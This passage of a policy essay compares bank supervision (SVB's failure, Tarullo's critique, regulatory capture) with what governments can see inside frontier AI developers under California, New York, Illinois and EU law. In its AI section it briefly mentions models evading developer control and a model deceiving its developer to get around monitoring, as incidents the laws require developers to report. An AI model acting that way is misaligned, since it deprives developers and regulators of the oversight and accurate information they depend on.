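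| November 2022 | Bond losses had become very large | Criticised the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk |
| End of 2022 | Reported equity was $15 billion, but at market prices it was minus $3 billion | Had still not forced a change |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold, and sought new capital | |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day | Closed the bank on 10 March |

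Bank analysts already knew about SVB's bond losses, so supervisors did not need inside access to find them. Inside access did add some valuable details, such as the failed stress test and the changes to the models. According to Tarullo, the Federal Reserve's Inspector General found that supervisors were reassured by the bonds' high credit quality and did not realise that higher interest rates had reduced the cash the bank could get for them. They also paid much more attention to how SVB managed its liquidity risk than to how much cash it could raise.

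The supervisors may have had a better reason for their calm. Banks usually raise the interest they pay on deposits slowly, so deposits become more profitable as market rates rise, and this can offset losses on bonds. Tarullo thinks the supervisors may have counted on this. But a bank benefits only if its depositors stay, and SVB's customers were already withdrawing money in 2022 because they were raising less from investors.

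After reviewing its own work, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities and had not done enough about those they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Federal Reserve staff in Washington had also used a model that showed a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but nobody followed up. Supervisors had therefore misjudged the most dangerous risk and been slow to act on others.

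The review also blamed a change in supervisory policy, which it said had lowered standards. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls the conclusions on this the review's most interesting and most nebulous. Tarullo could not tell from the official reports how much of the delay came from patient supervisors at the bank and how much from senior officials who were slow to approve tougher action or demanded too much proof.

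### Why Tarullo expects more failures

Tarullo, a law professor who oversaw bank supervision as a Federal Reserve governor after the financial crisis, argues that such failures will recur even under leaders who want strict supervision. He thinks that supervision is valuable and usually fairly effective, but that the way agencies work makes occasional spectacular failures likely.

One reason is that Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks. In the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules, supervisors decided this case by case. Capital and liquidity rules now largely set the standard, so it is unclear what more supervisors should require of a bank that follows them. The three US banks that failed in the spring of 2023 (SVB, Signature and First Republic) had mostly complied with these rules.

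Tarullo suggests that supervisors should keep banks about as safe as the rules intended, and step in when a bank finds a way to satisfy the rules while taking more risk. Under this standard, SVB's supervisors could not have used its healthy capital ratio to dismiss concerns about its bonds. But they would still have had to judge how large a hidden loss was too large, and Tarullo accepts that the standard doesn't give supervisors a list of actions to take.

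Few people support strict supervision while the economy is doing well, also because almost everybody wants more credit. In January 2006, the US agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth, and held a hearing that September. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them after large losses on commercial property.

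Supervising large banks has also become harder. Tarullo calculates that the assets of the five largest US banking groups more than tripled between 1999 and 2024 after adjusting for inflation, and much of the growth was in complicated trading businesses. The number of OCC examiners grew by only about 27% over the same period. He thinks the average supervisor at a large bank probably lacks the expertise to detect hidden risks.

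Outsiders also can't easily tell whether supervisors are doing well. Milldale's managers will complain to the examiners' superiors or to a member of Congress if the examiners are too strict, but they have no reason to complain if the examiners are too lenient, and nobody else knows. The leniency may do no visible harm until property prices fall years later. Even senior officials at the agency can't easily judge the examiners' work, because they rely on the examiners to tell them about the bank.

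Tarullo focuses on supervisors' careers inside the agency. He is sceptical of the popular theory that they go easy on banks in the hope of working for them. The agency's leaders can't follow every bank, so they set priorities, which over time become a checklist. Suppose the checklist for Milldale's team covers cyber security and overdue consumer loans, but one member is worried about office buildings. She would need several weeks to investigate, and her superiors might then dismiss her concern. If Milldale's managers heard that she had been overruled, they might stop taking her seriously. If she sticks to the checklist and the bank fails in three years, she can at least show that she did what the agency asked.

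Over the years, Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether fear of a damning report after a failure would outweigh this. They generally answered that any given failure is unlikely and far off, while displeasing their superiors has immediate consequences. He calls this survey "decidedly unscientific", but it explains how leaders who want strict supervision can, by adding to the list, make it less likely that anyone will notice a new kind of risk.

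The checklist can also make supervisors fussy, because they have to show that they have covered each item. They then make demands about minor procedures and don't mention larger dangers. SVB's many open findings and its supervisors' interest in process fit this explanation well. They also fit a simpler one, that supervisors wanted to act but understood that their leaders preferred lighter supervision. Tarullo mentions both explanations but can't separate them, because the official reports contain very little about what supervisors said to each other. If the leaders' preferences were to blame, a shorter checklist would not have helped much.

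Political control may now add to these problems. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. Leaders of the OCC and the FDIC would then have more reason to favour short-term growth.

### Possible remedies

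Tarullo rejects replacing supervisors' judgement with stricter rules, because capital requirements would have to rise enormously to cover every risk that a bank might hide. Banks would then lend much less, or the lending would move to firms that the rules don't cover. He thinks a moderate increase in capital requirements might still be prudent, since supervision will sometimes fail.

A simpler reform would set deadlines for deciding whether to take tougher action against a bank and name the officials responsible. GAO made a similar suggestion after the failures of 2023. This could have helped with the demands SVB had not met, and it would have shown who was causing the delay, but it would not have made anyone more concerned about the bank's bonds. Publishing more supervisory findings has the same limitation, and supervisors might respond by putting less in writing.

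Other reformers want to pay supervisors bonuses linked to the market price of their bank's shares and bonds. But investors can't price risks they don't know about, and a bank may fail long after the supervisor responsible has left. Blame is also hard to divide within a team.

The Federal Reserve has tried a more expensive method on the eight largest and most interconnected US banks. Committees bring together economists, specialists in financial markets and the teams that supervise these banks, so that a supervisor can mention a tentative concern to colleagues without making a formal case. Tarullo thinks this improves the chance of finding new risks, but people who worked in the system have told him that it had begun to grow rigid. There are also far too few experienced staff to do the same for thousands of smaller banks.

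Tarullo ultimately places most hope in artificial intelligence, though he concedes that this sounds like a deus ex machina. An agency would give its own AI model banks' reports, confidential examination findings and market information. The model would flag possible problems, at first only as a supplement to the normal examination programme. Supervisors would have to investigate each one and record their findings, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Tarullo points out that software has no career to protect, so the prospect of having its warnings dismissed would not stop it from raising them.

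The Federal Reserve already had a model that flagged SVB, but nobody followed up. A requirement to record decisions might therefore do more good than an AI model, and agencies could introduce that requirement now. An AI model would also have to be trained on past failures, and few large banks have failed. If it flagged hundreds of harmless anomalies, supervisors would have even more to check.

### The failures that supervisors prevented

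All three cases come from investigations of things that went wrong. Tarullo himself points out that supervisors' successes are confidential and often can't be identified even with full access to the files. By contrast, US law has since 1991 required an inspector general to review any bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund (currently more than $50 million).

If supervisors found dangerous weaknesses at 100 banks and got 90 to fix them in time, but the other ten failed, inspectors general would write ten reports, each describing warnings that supervisors missed or neglected. The public would see supervision fail in ten cases out of ten, when it had failed in ten out of 100. The real numbers are unknown, but supervisors probably saved some of the badly rated banks that survived the 1980s.

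Hindsight makes the reports even harsher. Many banks had large bond losses in 2022, and a supervisor who did not intervene at one of them looks foolish only if that bank later failed. A fairer test would compare what supervisors wrote about SVB with what they wrote about similar banks at the same time, before anybody knew which would survive. The reviewers also choose what to include, and they may want to protect or blame their colleagues.

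But looking only at failures also misses some bad supervision. If examiners overlook a terrible loan book and the economy then improves, the bank survives and no inspector general investigates. Tarullo notes that many poor decisions must go undetected in this way. Reports on failed banks therefore can't establish how often supervisors make mistakes, or even whether the true rate is higher or lower than the reports suggest. They are better evidence of what happened to information inside an agency. The OCC received reports of limit breaches, and SVB's supervisors knew about the failed stress test, regardless of how many other banks they may have saved.

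Studies of large samples of banks avoid much of the bias, and Tarullo thinks they show that supervision has made banks safer on the whole. He doubts that it makes them safe enough, because three of the 25 largest US banks failed within a few months of each other in 2023. This overstates his case a little, since Signature ranked 29th by his own figures and First Republic might have survived if the other two had not frightened its depositors. That leaves two clear supervisory failures, both during the same rise in interest rates, which is too few to estimate how often supervision fails.

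Still, one large failure can do more damage than many small ones. SVB's collapse endangered other mid-sized banks, and the government had to protect SVB's uninsured depositors and offer banks emergency loans on generous terms. Even an excellent supervisory record across thousands of small banks might not make up for that damage.

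## What does direct access cost, and can it make the information worse?

SVB's supervisors failed to use some of the information they saw, but their access to it did no harm. A more serious objection to direct access is that firms may stop investigating their own risks once they know officials can read the results.

Suppose Milldale's chief risk officer is considering a study of which office tenants are likely to leave. If the agency sees the bank's internal data, a bad result will force Milldale to set aside more money at once. If the bank never does the study, it can honestly say that it doesn't know. The truthful-reporting condition, qF ≥ g, doesn't discourage Milldale from skipping the study, because skipping it involves no false report.

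### When a bank would rather not know

*Regulating a model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2019) treats this worry as a game between a bank and a regulator. The bank wants to invest in a risky project, which the regulator can forbid. The regulator can't assess the project itself, so it relies on the bank's risk models. The regulator first announces q, the chance that it will discover every model the bank has built. The bank then chooses which models to build and which to show. The regulator allows the project if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, but the bank also wants to invest in some projects that lose money overall, because its creditors would bear part of the loss.

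This example comes from the paper, with the amounts changed to millions of dollars. A bank owes its creditors $100 million and has $100 million in cash, plus some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that will pay either $200 million or nothing. Four situations are equally likely, and nobody can tell which is real without a model.

| Situation | Chance of success | Bank's other assets | Average gain to everyone | Average gain to shareholders |
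|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $30m | −$80m | −$17m |
| B | 40% | $30m | −$20m | +$22m |
| C | 40% | $80m | −$20m | −$8m |
| D | 80% | $100m | +$60m | +$60m |

In situation B the project is bad, but shareholders want it anyway. If it fails, the creditors get only $30 million of their $100 million, so on average the project shifts $42 million of losses onto them.

The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the situation, or a rough one, which shows only whether it is A. If the regulator sees everything, it would allow the project only in D when the bank has the precise model, and shareholders would gain $15 million on average (a quarter of $60 million). With only the rough model, the regulator would allow the project in B, C and D, because the project is worthwhile across the three taken together, and shareholders would gain $18.5 million. The bank therefore builds only the rough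 model.

If the regulator sees only what the bank shows it, the bank builds both models. It shows the rough one to get permission and uses the precise one to avoid project C, which would lose its shareholders money and also harm everyone else.

A regulator that looks some of the time can do better than either. The precise model saves shareholders $8 million in C, but costs them $22 million in B if the regulator finds it. The bank will therefore build it as long as

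q ≤ 8/22, or about 36%

| Chance that the regulator sees every model | What the bank builds | Average gain to shareholders | Average gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Both models | $20.5m | $10m |
| 36% | Both models | $18.5m | $11.8m |
| 100% | Rough model only | $18.5m | $5m |
| 100%, if the bank owes only $80m | Precise model | $15m | $15m |

The last row shows a case where full access is best. With less debt, shareholders would lose $20 million in C and gain only $10 million in B, so they want the precise model even though the regulator will read it. Leitner and Yilmaz find that full access can also be best at the opposite extreme, when precise information is worth so little to a bank that the bank would produce it only if the regulator hardly ever looked. The regulator would then learn almost nothing from the better models, so it may prefer to see everything and accept cruder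 ones. Limiting access makes sense for banks between these extremes, but a regulator would struggle to identify them.

Penalties can backfire in the same way. A fine for knowingly making a bad investment gives a bank another reason not to know.

Leitner and Yilmaz do not test this theory, which also assumes that the regulator can't tell the bank which models to build. Real supervisors can at least complain when a bank measures its risks badly, as SVB's supervisors did about its interest rate risk. The Italian banks in the study of surprise inspections hired more staff to monitor their lending afterwards, rather than choosing to know less about it. Banks also need to know about their borrowers in order to set interest rates, even if others can see that information.

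However, a bank can keep what it knows out of the model that the regulator uses, as the German banks apparently did when they charged higher interest on loans they reported as safer. Leitner and Yilmaz warn that if a supervisor used those interest rates to set the banks' capital, banks might respond by learning less about their borrowers.

Self-reporting can have the same effect. Leitner and Yilmaz cite Polinsky and Shavell, who showed that companies may gather less information about their products' risks if they have to disclose them. The theory is therefore an argument against using a firm's information to punish it, whether the firm reported it or the regulator accessed it directly. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* presents another theoretical model, in which audits discourage banks from choosing the risk model that lets them hold the least capital. Both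 effects could be real, and nobody seems to have measured which is larger.

### What airlines tell their regulator

If the regulator could commit to allowing some bad projects, the bank would have more reason to build the precise model. Aviation regulators make a similar commitment by limiting how they will use information about mistakes.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's didn't hear about it.

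Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, is not allowed to use the reports as evidence unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days will usually escape a fine or suspension, as long as it was inadvertent and the pilot has no recent violations.

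Many airlines also analyse data recorded on ordinary flights. In FAA-approved programmes, they share combined data that don't identify the crews. The FAA promises not to use the data against the airline or its staff, except for crime or deliberate wrongdoing. The data can show, for example, that crews often approach a particular runway too fast, even if no single flight came close to crashing. Airlines can then change their training, or the FAA can change the approach.

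Protected reporting would be harder to copy in banking. When a pilot reports that she misread an altitude, the danger has usually passed, and the FAA loses little by not punishing her. Milldale's doubtful loans would still be on its books after it reported them. An agency could promise not to fine the bank for them, but it couldn't promise to ignore them when setting the bank's capital requirement. Protected reporting might work better for near misses, such as a breach of a trading limit that caused no loss.

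Voluntary reports also cover only what people choose to report, so the FAA still inspects airlines. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines, whose compliance manager was a former FAA inspector, told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted this as a voluntary disclosure, which normally protects an airline from a fine, and let Southwest keep flying the aircraft before it had checked them. Six turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

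### Supervisors who take the bank's side

Regulatory capture means that an agency serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. Supervisors may hope for a job at a bank. After years of working with its managers, they may come to share the managers' outlook, or avoid decisions that would spoil the relationship. They may also rely on the bank for information they can't judge sceptically.

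A resident team has far more contact with bankers than an analyst who reads forms, so its members are probably more likely to adopt the bank's outlook. But they should also depend less on what the bank tells them, so direct access doesn't obviously increase capture overall. A data pull involves little contact with bankers and might even reduce it.

GAO studied the OCC, which had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks. GAO found weak safeguards against capture but did not show that anyone had been captured. In two of the three examinations whose files it read, examiners had proposed formal demands that were missing from the final letter to the bank, and the files didn't explain how the team had decided to drop them. One final letter was apparently the ninth draft, but the OCC's policy had required the team to delete the earlier eight.

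Bankers had an incentive to press for such changes because some earned bonuses for avoiding the OCC's demands. Bankers sometimes bypassed the examiners and appealed to senior officials. Six of the 69 employees GAO interviewed said some of these officials dealt with the bank themselves and might not tell the examiners.

From 2015 to 2017, 86 employees told the OCC that they were leaving for a bank or a similar firm. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank's officials. The OCC reviewed the past work of some departing staff for signs of favouritism, and one of its 16 reviews found a possible violation. This is somewhat reassuring, but reviewers could not check drafts that no longer existed. RegReport's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020) describes a similar gap at the FDIC, which had no process for finding out where its departing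 examiners were going.

The usual remedies make supervision harder in other ways. The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team to a different bank every five years. The new head brings a fresh perspective but has to learn how a very complicated bank works. Leaders of smaller groups within the team change positions only every ten years, and can stay at the same bank by switching from credit risk to, say, asset management. Senior examiners must wait a year after they leave before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. A longer cooling-off period for more people would do more to prevent favours but make it harder to hire experts.

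Wills recommends more reviews that examine the same issue at several firms, as the ECB did with commercial property. An examiner who has got used to Milldale's loan grades might notice that they are too generous after seeing how five other banks grade loans on similar offices. Such reviews would also make it harder for one friendly supervisor to protect a bank, though they wouldn't help if the supervisors of all six banks tended to miss the same problem.

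Another option is to move supervisors out of the banks' offices. The OCC planned to do this, but its head dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

Better record-keeping is probably the cheapest remedy. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations, but GAO now lists seven of the nine as implemented. Examiners must record why they dropped a proposed demand. As of October 2024, however, the OCC had not added a check for conflicts of interest to its process for assigning staff to examinations.

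### Leaks, false comfort and expense

The more information a regulator holds, the more a breach can expose, and a breach can also reduce the regulator's access to information. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had read its staff's emails, which included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon then sent the agency less information electronically.

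A supervisor's own staff can also leak information. In 2014 an employee of the New York Fed passed confidential documents about a bank to a former colleague who had joined Goldman Sachs. Goldman fired the former colleague and later paid penalties of $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

Supervisors can reduce the danger of a leak by reading the most sensitive material on the firm's systems, as the New York Fed's teams could, instead of taking copies. A data warehouse like Rwanda's is riskier because it puts many firms' records in one place. But when supervisors read records on a firm's systems, the firm can see what they are reading, which might warn it of what they suspect.

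Access can also give false comfort. Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, reassured hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had examined his firm. It had done so several times without discovering that his trades were fictitious. Banks may not advertise their ratings, but people know they are supervised. A bank's own managers may also take silence for approval. If supervisors had received Milldale's watch list every month and never mentioned the office loans, the managers could reasonably conclude that the supervisors weren't worried.

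Direct access is also expensive. The OCC had an average of 36 examiners for each large bank, and banks have to employ people to answer their questions. Yet *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) found that the market value of small US banks' equity fell by about 7% relative to its book value when supervision became lighter. Bisetti argues that supervisors had been monitoring managers for the shareholders, who then had to do more of it themselves. The result may not hold for the largest banks, whose investors can afford to do their own research and may expect the government to rescue a bank in trouble.

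### Narrower supervision in the United States

Michelle Bowman, a former banker who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, thinks US supervisors have used their access badly. Shortly before her promotion, she pointed to an "odd mismatch" between large banks' finances and their ratings (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman calls for ‘system maintenance’ on Fed supervision, rules, applications*, 2025). She suspected that examiners were marking banks down for subjective concerns about things like computer systems and governance, and said they needed too little justification to act. In *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, she argues that such concerns distract supervisors from the risks that can sink a bank.

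In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and paperwork. The OCC and the FDIC had proposed similar changes that month, according to Simpson Thacher's *Fed issues new principles to significantly shift bank supervisory priorities* (2025). The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025) reports that banks will be able to certify some matters themselves, which moves part of supervision back towards self-reporting. Bowman's 30% cut in supervisory staff comes mostly from not replacing people who leave.

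SVB's supervisors made many findings and were concerned with process, which gives Bowman's argument some support. But weak controls are often the first sign of a financial risk. An examiner could have dismissed JPMorgan's change of risk model and its limit breaches as procedural matters until the losses appeared. Bowman says the new approach is "not about narrowing our focus" (quoted in Federal Reserve, 2025), but fewer examiners will have to decide quickly which procedural problems matter.

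Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, says the changes will make it harder for examiners to act before risks build up. He also expects the staff cuts to make supervisors slower and less able to look ahead. According to Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*, some examiners took the new policy to mean that they shouldn't be tough on banks, and several people said supervisors had sidelined examiners after banks complained to Bowman. These accounts are anonymous, but if true, they illustrate Tarullo's argument that supervisors avoid displeasing their superiors. Tarullo told the newspaper that examiners learn not to push when they see colleagues reprimanded for it.

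In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one leader responsible for all its supervisory work. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) says that examiners will stay where they are and keep the same banks. Bowman said that committees had delayed decisions and given supervisors "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. She cited a review she had commissioned into SVB's failure, which found that examiners had been slow to act.

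Her critics also want supervisors to act sooner, and a single responsible leader might help. In the earlier formula, r × n × j × a, this would raise a, the chance that supervisors act on a warning they have understood. But cutting the staff probably lowers n, the chance that they notice the warning. If a rose from 80% to 95% and n fell from 80% to 65%, with j steady at 80%, an agency that received every warning would act on 49% of them, down from 51%.

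## What may governments see inside AI developers under present law?

The Federal Reserve's examiners can ask to see any file in a bank. No US agency has a comparable standing power over frontier AI developers. Three states have passed laws that require developers to report some of their risks. The European Union goes further and can demand documents from developers and test their models. Companies voluntarily provide most of what governments see beyond this.

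### Reports to California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

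A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits these risks, and a report on each new model it releases. It can redact trade secrets and security details from both.

Officials also receive two kinds of confidential reports. Every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose a different "reasonable" schedule by telling the Office in writing. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

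The Act defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and even then the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not have come from a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose best model was stolen would therefore not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Milldale's form had a similar weakness with loans that were not yet overdue.

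The quarterly summaries could reveal problems earlier, but they cover "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that hasn't made an assessment has nothing to summarise. It can't openly refuse to make one, because it must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and must follow that framework. But it writes the framework itself, so it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess the risk. Leitner and Yilmaz's theory suggests that it might prefer not to assess the risk too thoroughly.

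The Act does not let the Office demand the test results behind a summary, inspect a developer's systems or run its models. The state's Attorney General can sue, and a court could then make the developer hand over documents, but the Attorney General would first need a reason to sue. General investigators such as the Federal Trade Commission can also compel companies to produce documents, but these investigators usually do so when they already suspect wrongdoing.

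The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the condition for honest reporting, qF ≥ g, a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million deters a developer from hiding something only if hiding it is worth less than $100,000. Even the smallest "large" developer has revenue 500 times the maximum fine. In practice, F is higher than $1 million, since one lie may involve several violations and a lawsuit would damage the company's reputation. But q is probably low, because nobody routinely checks the summaries.

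A developer can't punish staff who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who raises one. Employees' reports to the authorities are the main way the state could get information that the developer hasn't selected, but they depend on an employee recognising the problem and being brave enough to report it.

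New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is nearly identical to California's law in most respects. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that both states require summaries of internal risk without the underlying data, and neither state has an independent way to verify them.

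A new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The department supervises banks, so the new office could borrow staff who know how to examine a company, though it won't have a bank examiner's powers over AI developers. Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General will also enforce some of the law.

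Large developers must register with the office and help pay for it. The office can also write rules and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It might therefore be able to ask for test results as well as summaries without a new law, but that wording probably doesn't cover inspections. The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed this requirement.

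### Auditors in Illinois and California

The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The act requires the same quarterly summaries as the other two states and sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York. Unlike those states, Illinois also requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as the first US law to require such audits.

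The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, how it has deviated and how good its internal controls are.

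The state doesn't get the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact it. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted copy. The legislature seems to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one anyway, because it exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests. Officials might be able to get these documents through a lawsuit.

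The audit also checks compliance with only one section of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, published reports and quarterly summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would probably still look at incidents, since the developer's framework must explain how it identifies and responds to them, but it isn't clear that the auditor must check whether the developer reported every one. The auditor doesn't have to test models either, and a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still have a dangerous model.

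The Illinois auditor therefore plays much the same role as Milldale's accounting firm. A false summary would be riskier for the developer, because an outsider could compare it with the original assessment. But the state would learn about the discrepancy only from what was left unredacted. The fines are still small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

There may also be a shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins point out that accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers.

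California passed two laws in September 2026 that might help with this. The final text of one, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can revoke a designation for conflicts of interest or poor security. But the law explicitly does not require developers to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored it, calls the scheme voluntary. Designated auditors must report yearly to the state on their own methods and funding, but not on what they find at developers.

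The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only those on the register may audit compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it has audited. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with that company for a year after the audit. The final version stops them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. GAO had worried about bank examiners even with a one-year wait, so this is weak protection against auditors who hope to be hired.

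Congress may also consider audits. DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" when discussing proposals outside Illinois for independent audits.

### The European Union's power to ask and to test

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act gives officials a general right to see more than a developer has chosen to report. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the technical documents that the law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. Milldale's agency made a similar information request in March.

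Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model itself through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. The Commission can use this power only when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating serious risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Neither article mentions browsing a developer's internal records, as the New York Fed's teams could at a bank.

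The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of it would deter the company from hiding something worth €30 million.

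Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A signatory gives officials a detailed report on a powerful model, including test results, when it puts the model on the market. It must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains access to more tools. But the developer usually judges for itself whether a change is material, and a long series of small changes might never seem material. Signatories must also report serious incidents, even if they involve a model that is never released.

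It is less clear what the Commission would see of a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper say officials would mainly get the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures, because the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. Yet they also argue that most internal models legally count as on the market, since the developer has built them into systems for its own use. If so, detailed reports should be due for those models too. Kwon and Casper don't resolve this conflict, and they describe key boundaries of the law as untested.

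### Testing and audits by agreement

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models under agreements with developers, often before release. Because their staff can run their own tests instead of reading a summary of the developer's tests, they may learn more about a model than state officials in California or New York, who have no model to test even though they act under a law. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

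But a developer can decline, or offer a less capable model than the one its own staff use. The SEC's voluntary programme had the same weakness at Bear Stearns. Testing a model also doesn't show how the company uses it. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use versions internally that comply with any request, and may let models change code, start training runs or direct other models. A tester might correctly conclude that a model is good at hacking without learning that it has write access to the company's servers.

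The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is not legally enforceable, so it gives officials no right to see what the auditors find.

A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he knows a system in which companies hire auditors and a public agency can punish both the companies and the auditors. It is too early to tell whether his group will see the AI companies' data. The companies' own arrangements with outside assessors are separate from the accord, and some give far more access than any of these laws.

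### Models that regulators don't know about

Officials can make little use of a power to demand information if they don't know what to ask about. When a company releases a model, customers, rivals and outside researchers soon notice what it can do, but they may not notice a model that only the company's staff use.

Kwon and Casper describe the resulting problem as circular. A regulator normally decides whether the law covers an activity, then demands information about it, judges compliance and punishes violations. To decide whether the law covers an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for. But the regulator may have no right to demand this information until it has shown that the law applies.

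The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request. This is deeper access than any of the state laws provide, but the department would have to know which companies to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving someone outside the company access to a model, so a developer could ignore a request about an internal model for years without breaking the ban.

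Kwon and Casper may exaggerate the difficulty for the best-known companies. Very few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and regulators can name most of them. An agency with the power to demand information could ask each one to list every large model its staff use, and to update the list whenever it adds another. The circular problem is worse for a company that nobody suspects of having such a model.

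None of the three state laws specifically requires a list like this. New York and Illinois make large developers register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. However, New York's registration statement must contain "all the information required by the office" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*), and a developer must renew it after any material change. Illinois has very similar wording. If the agencies added internal models to the form, a developer might have to tell them each time it started using a new one. Developers could object that the form is meant for the sort of information the laws go on to list, such as names, addresses and owners.

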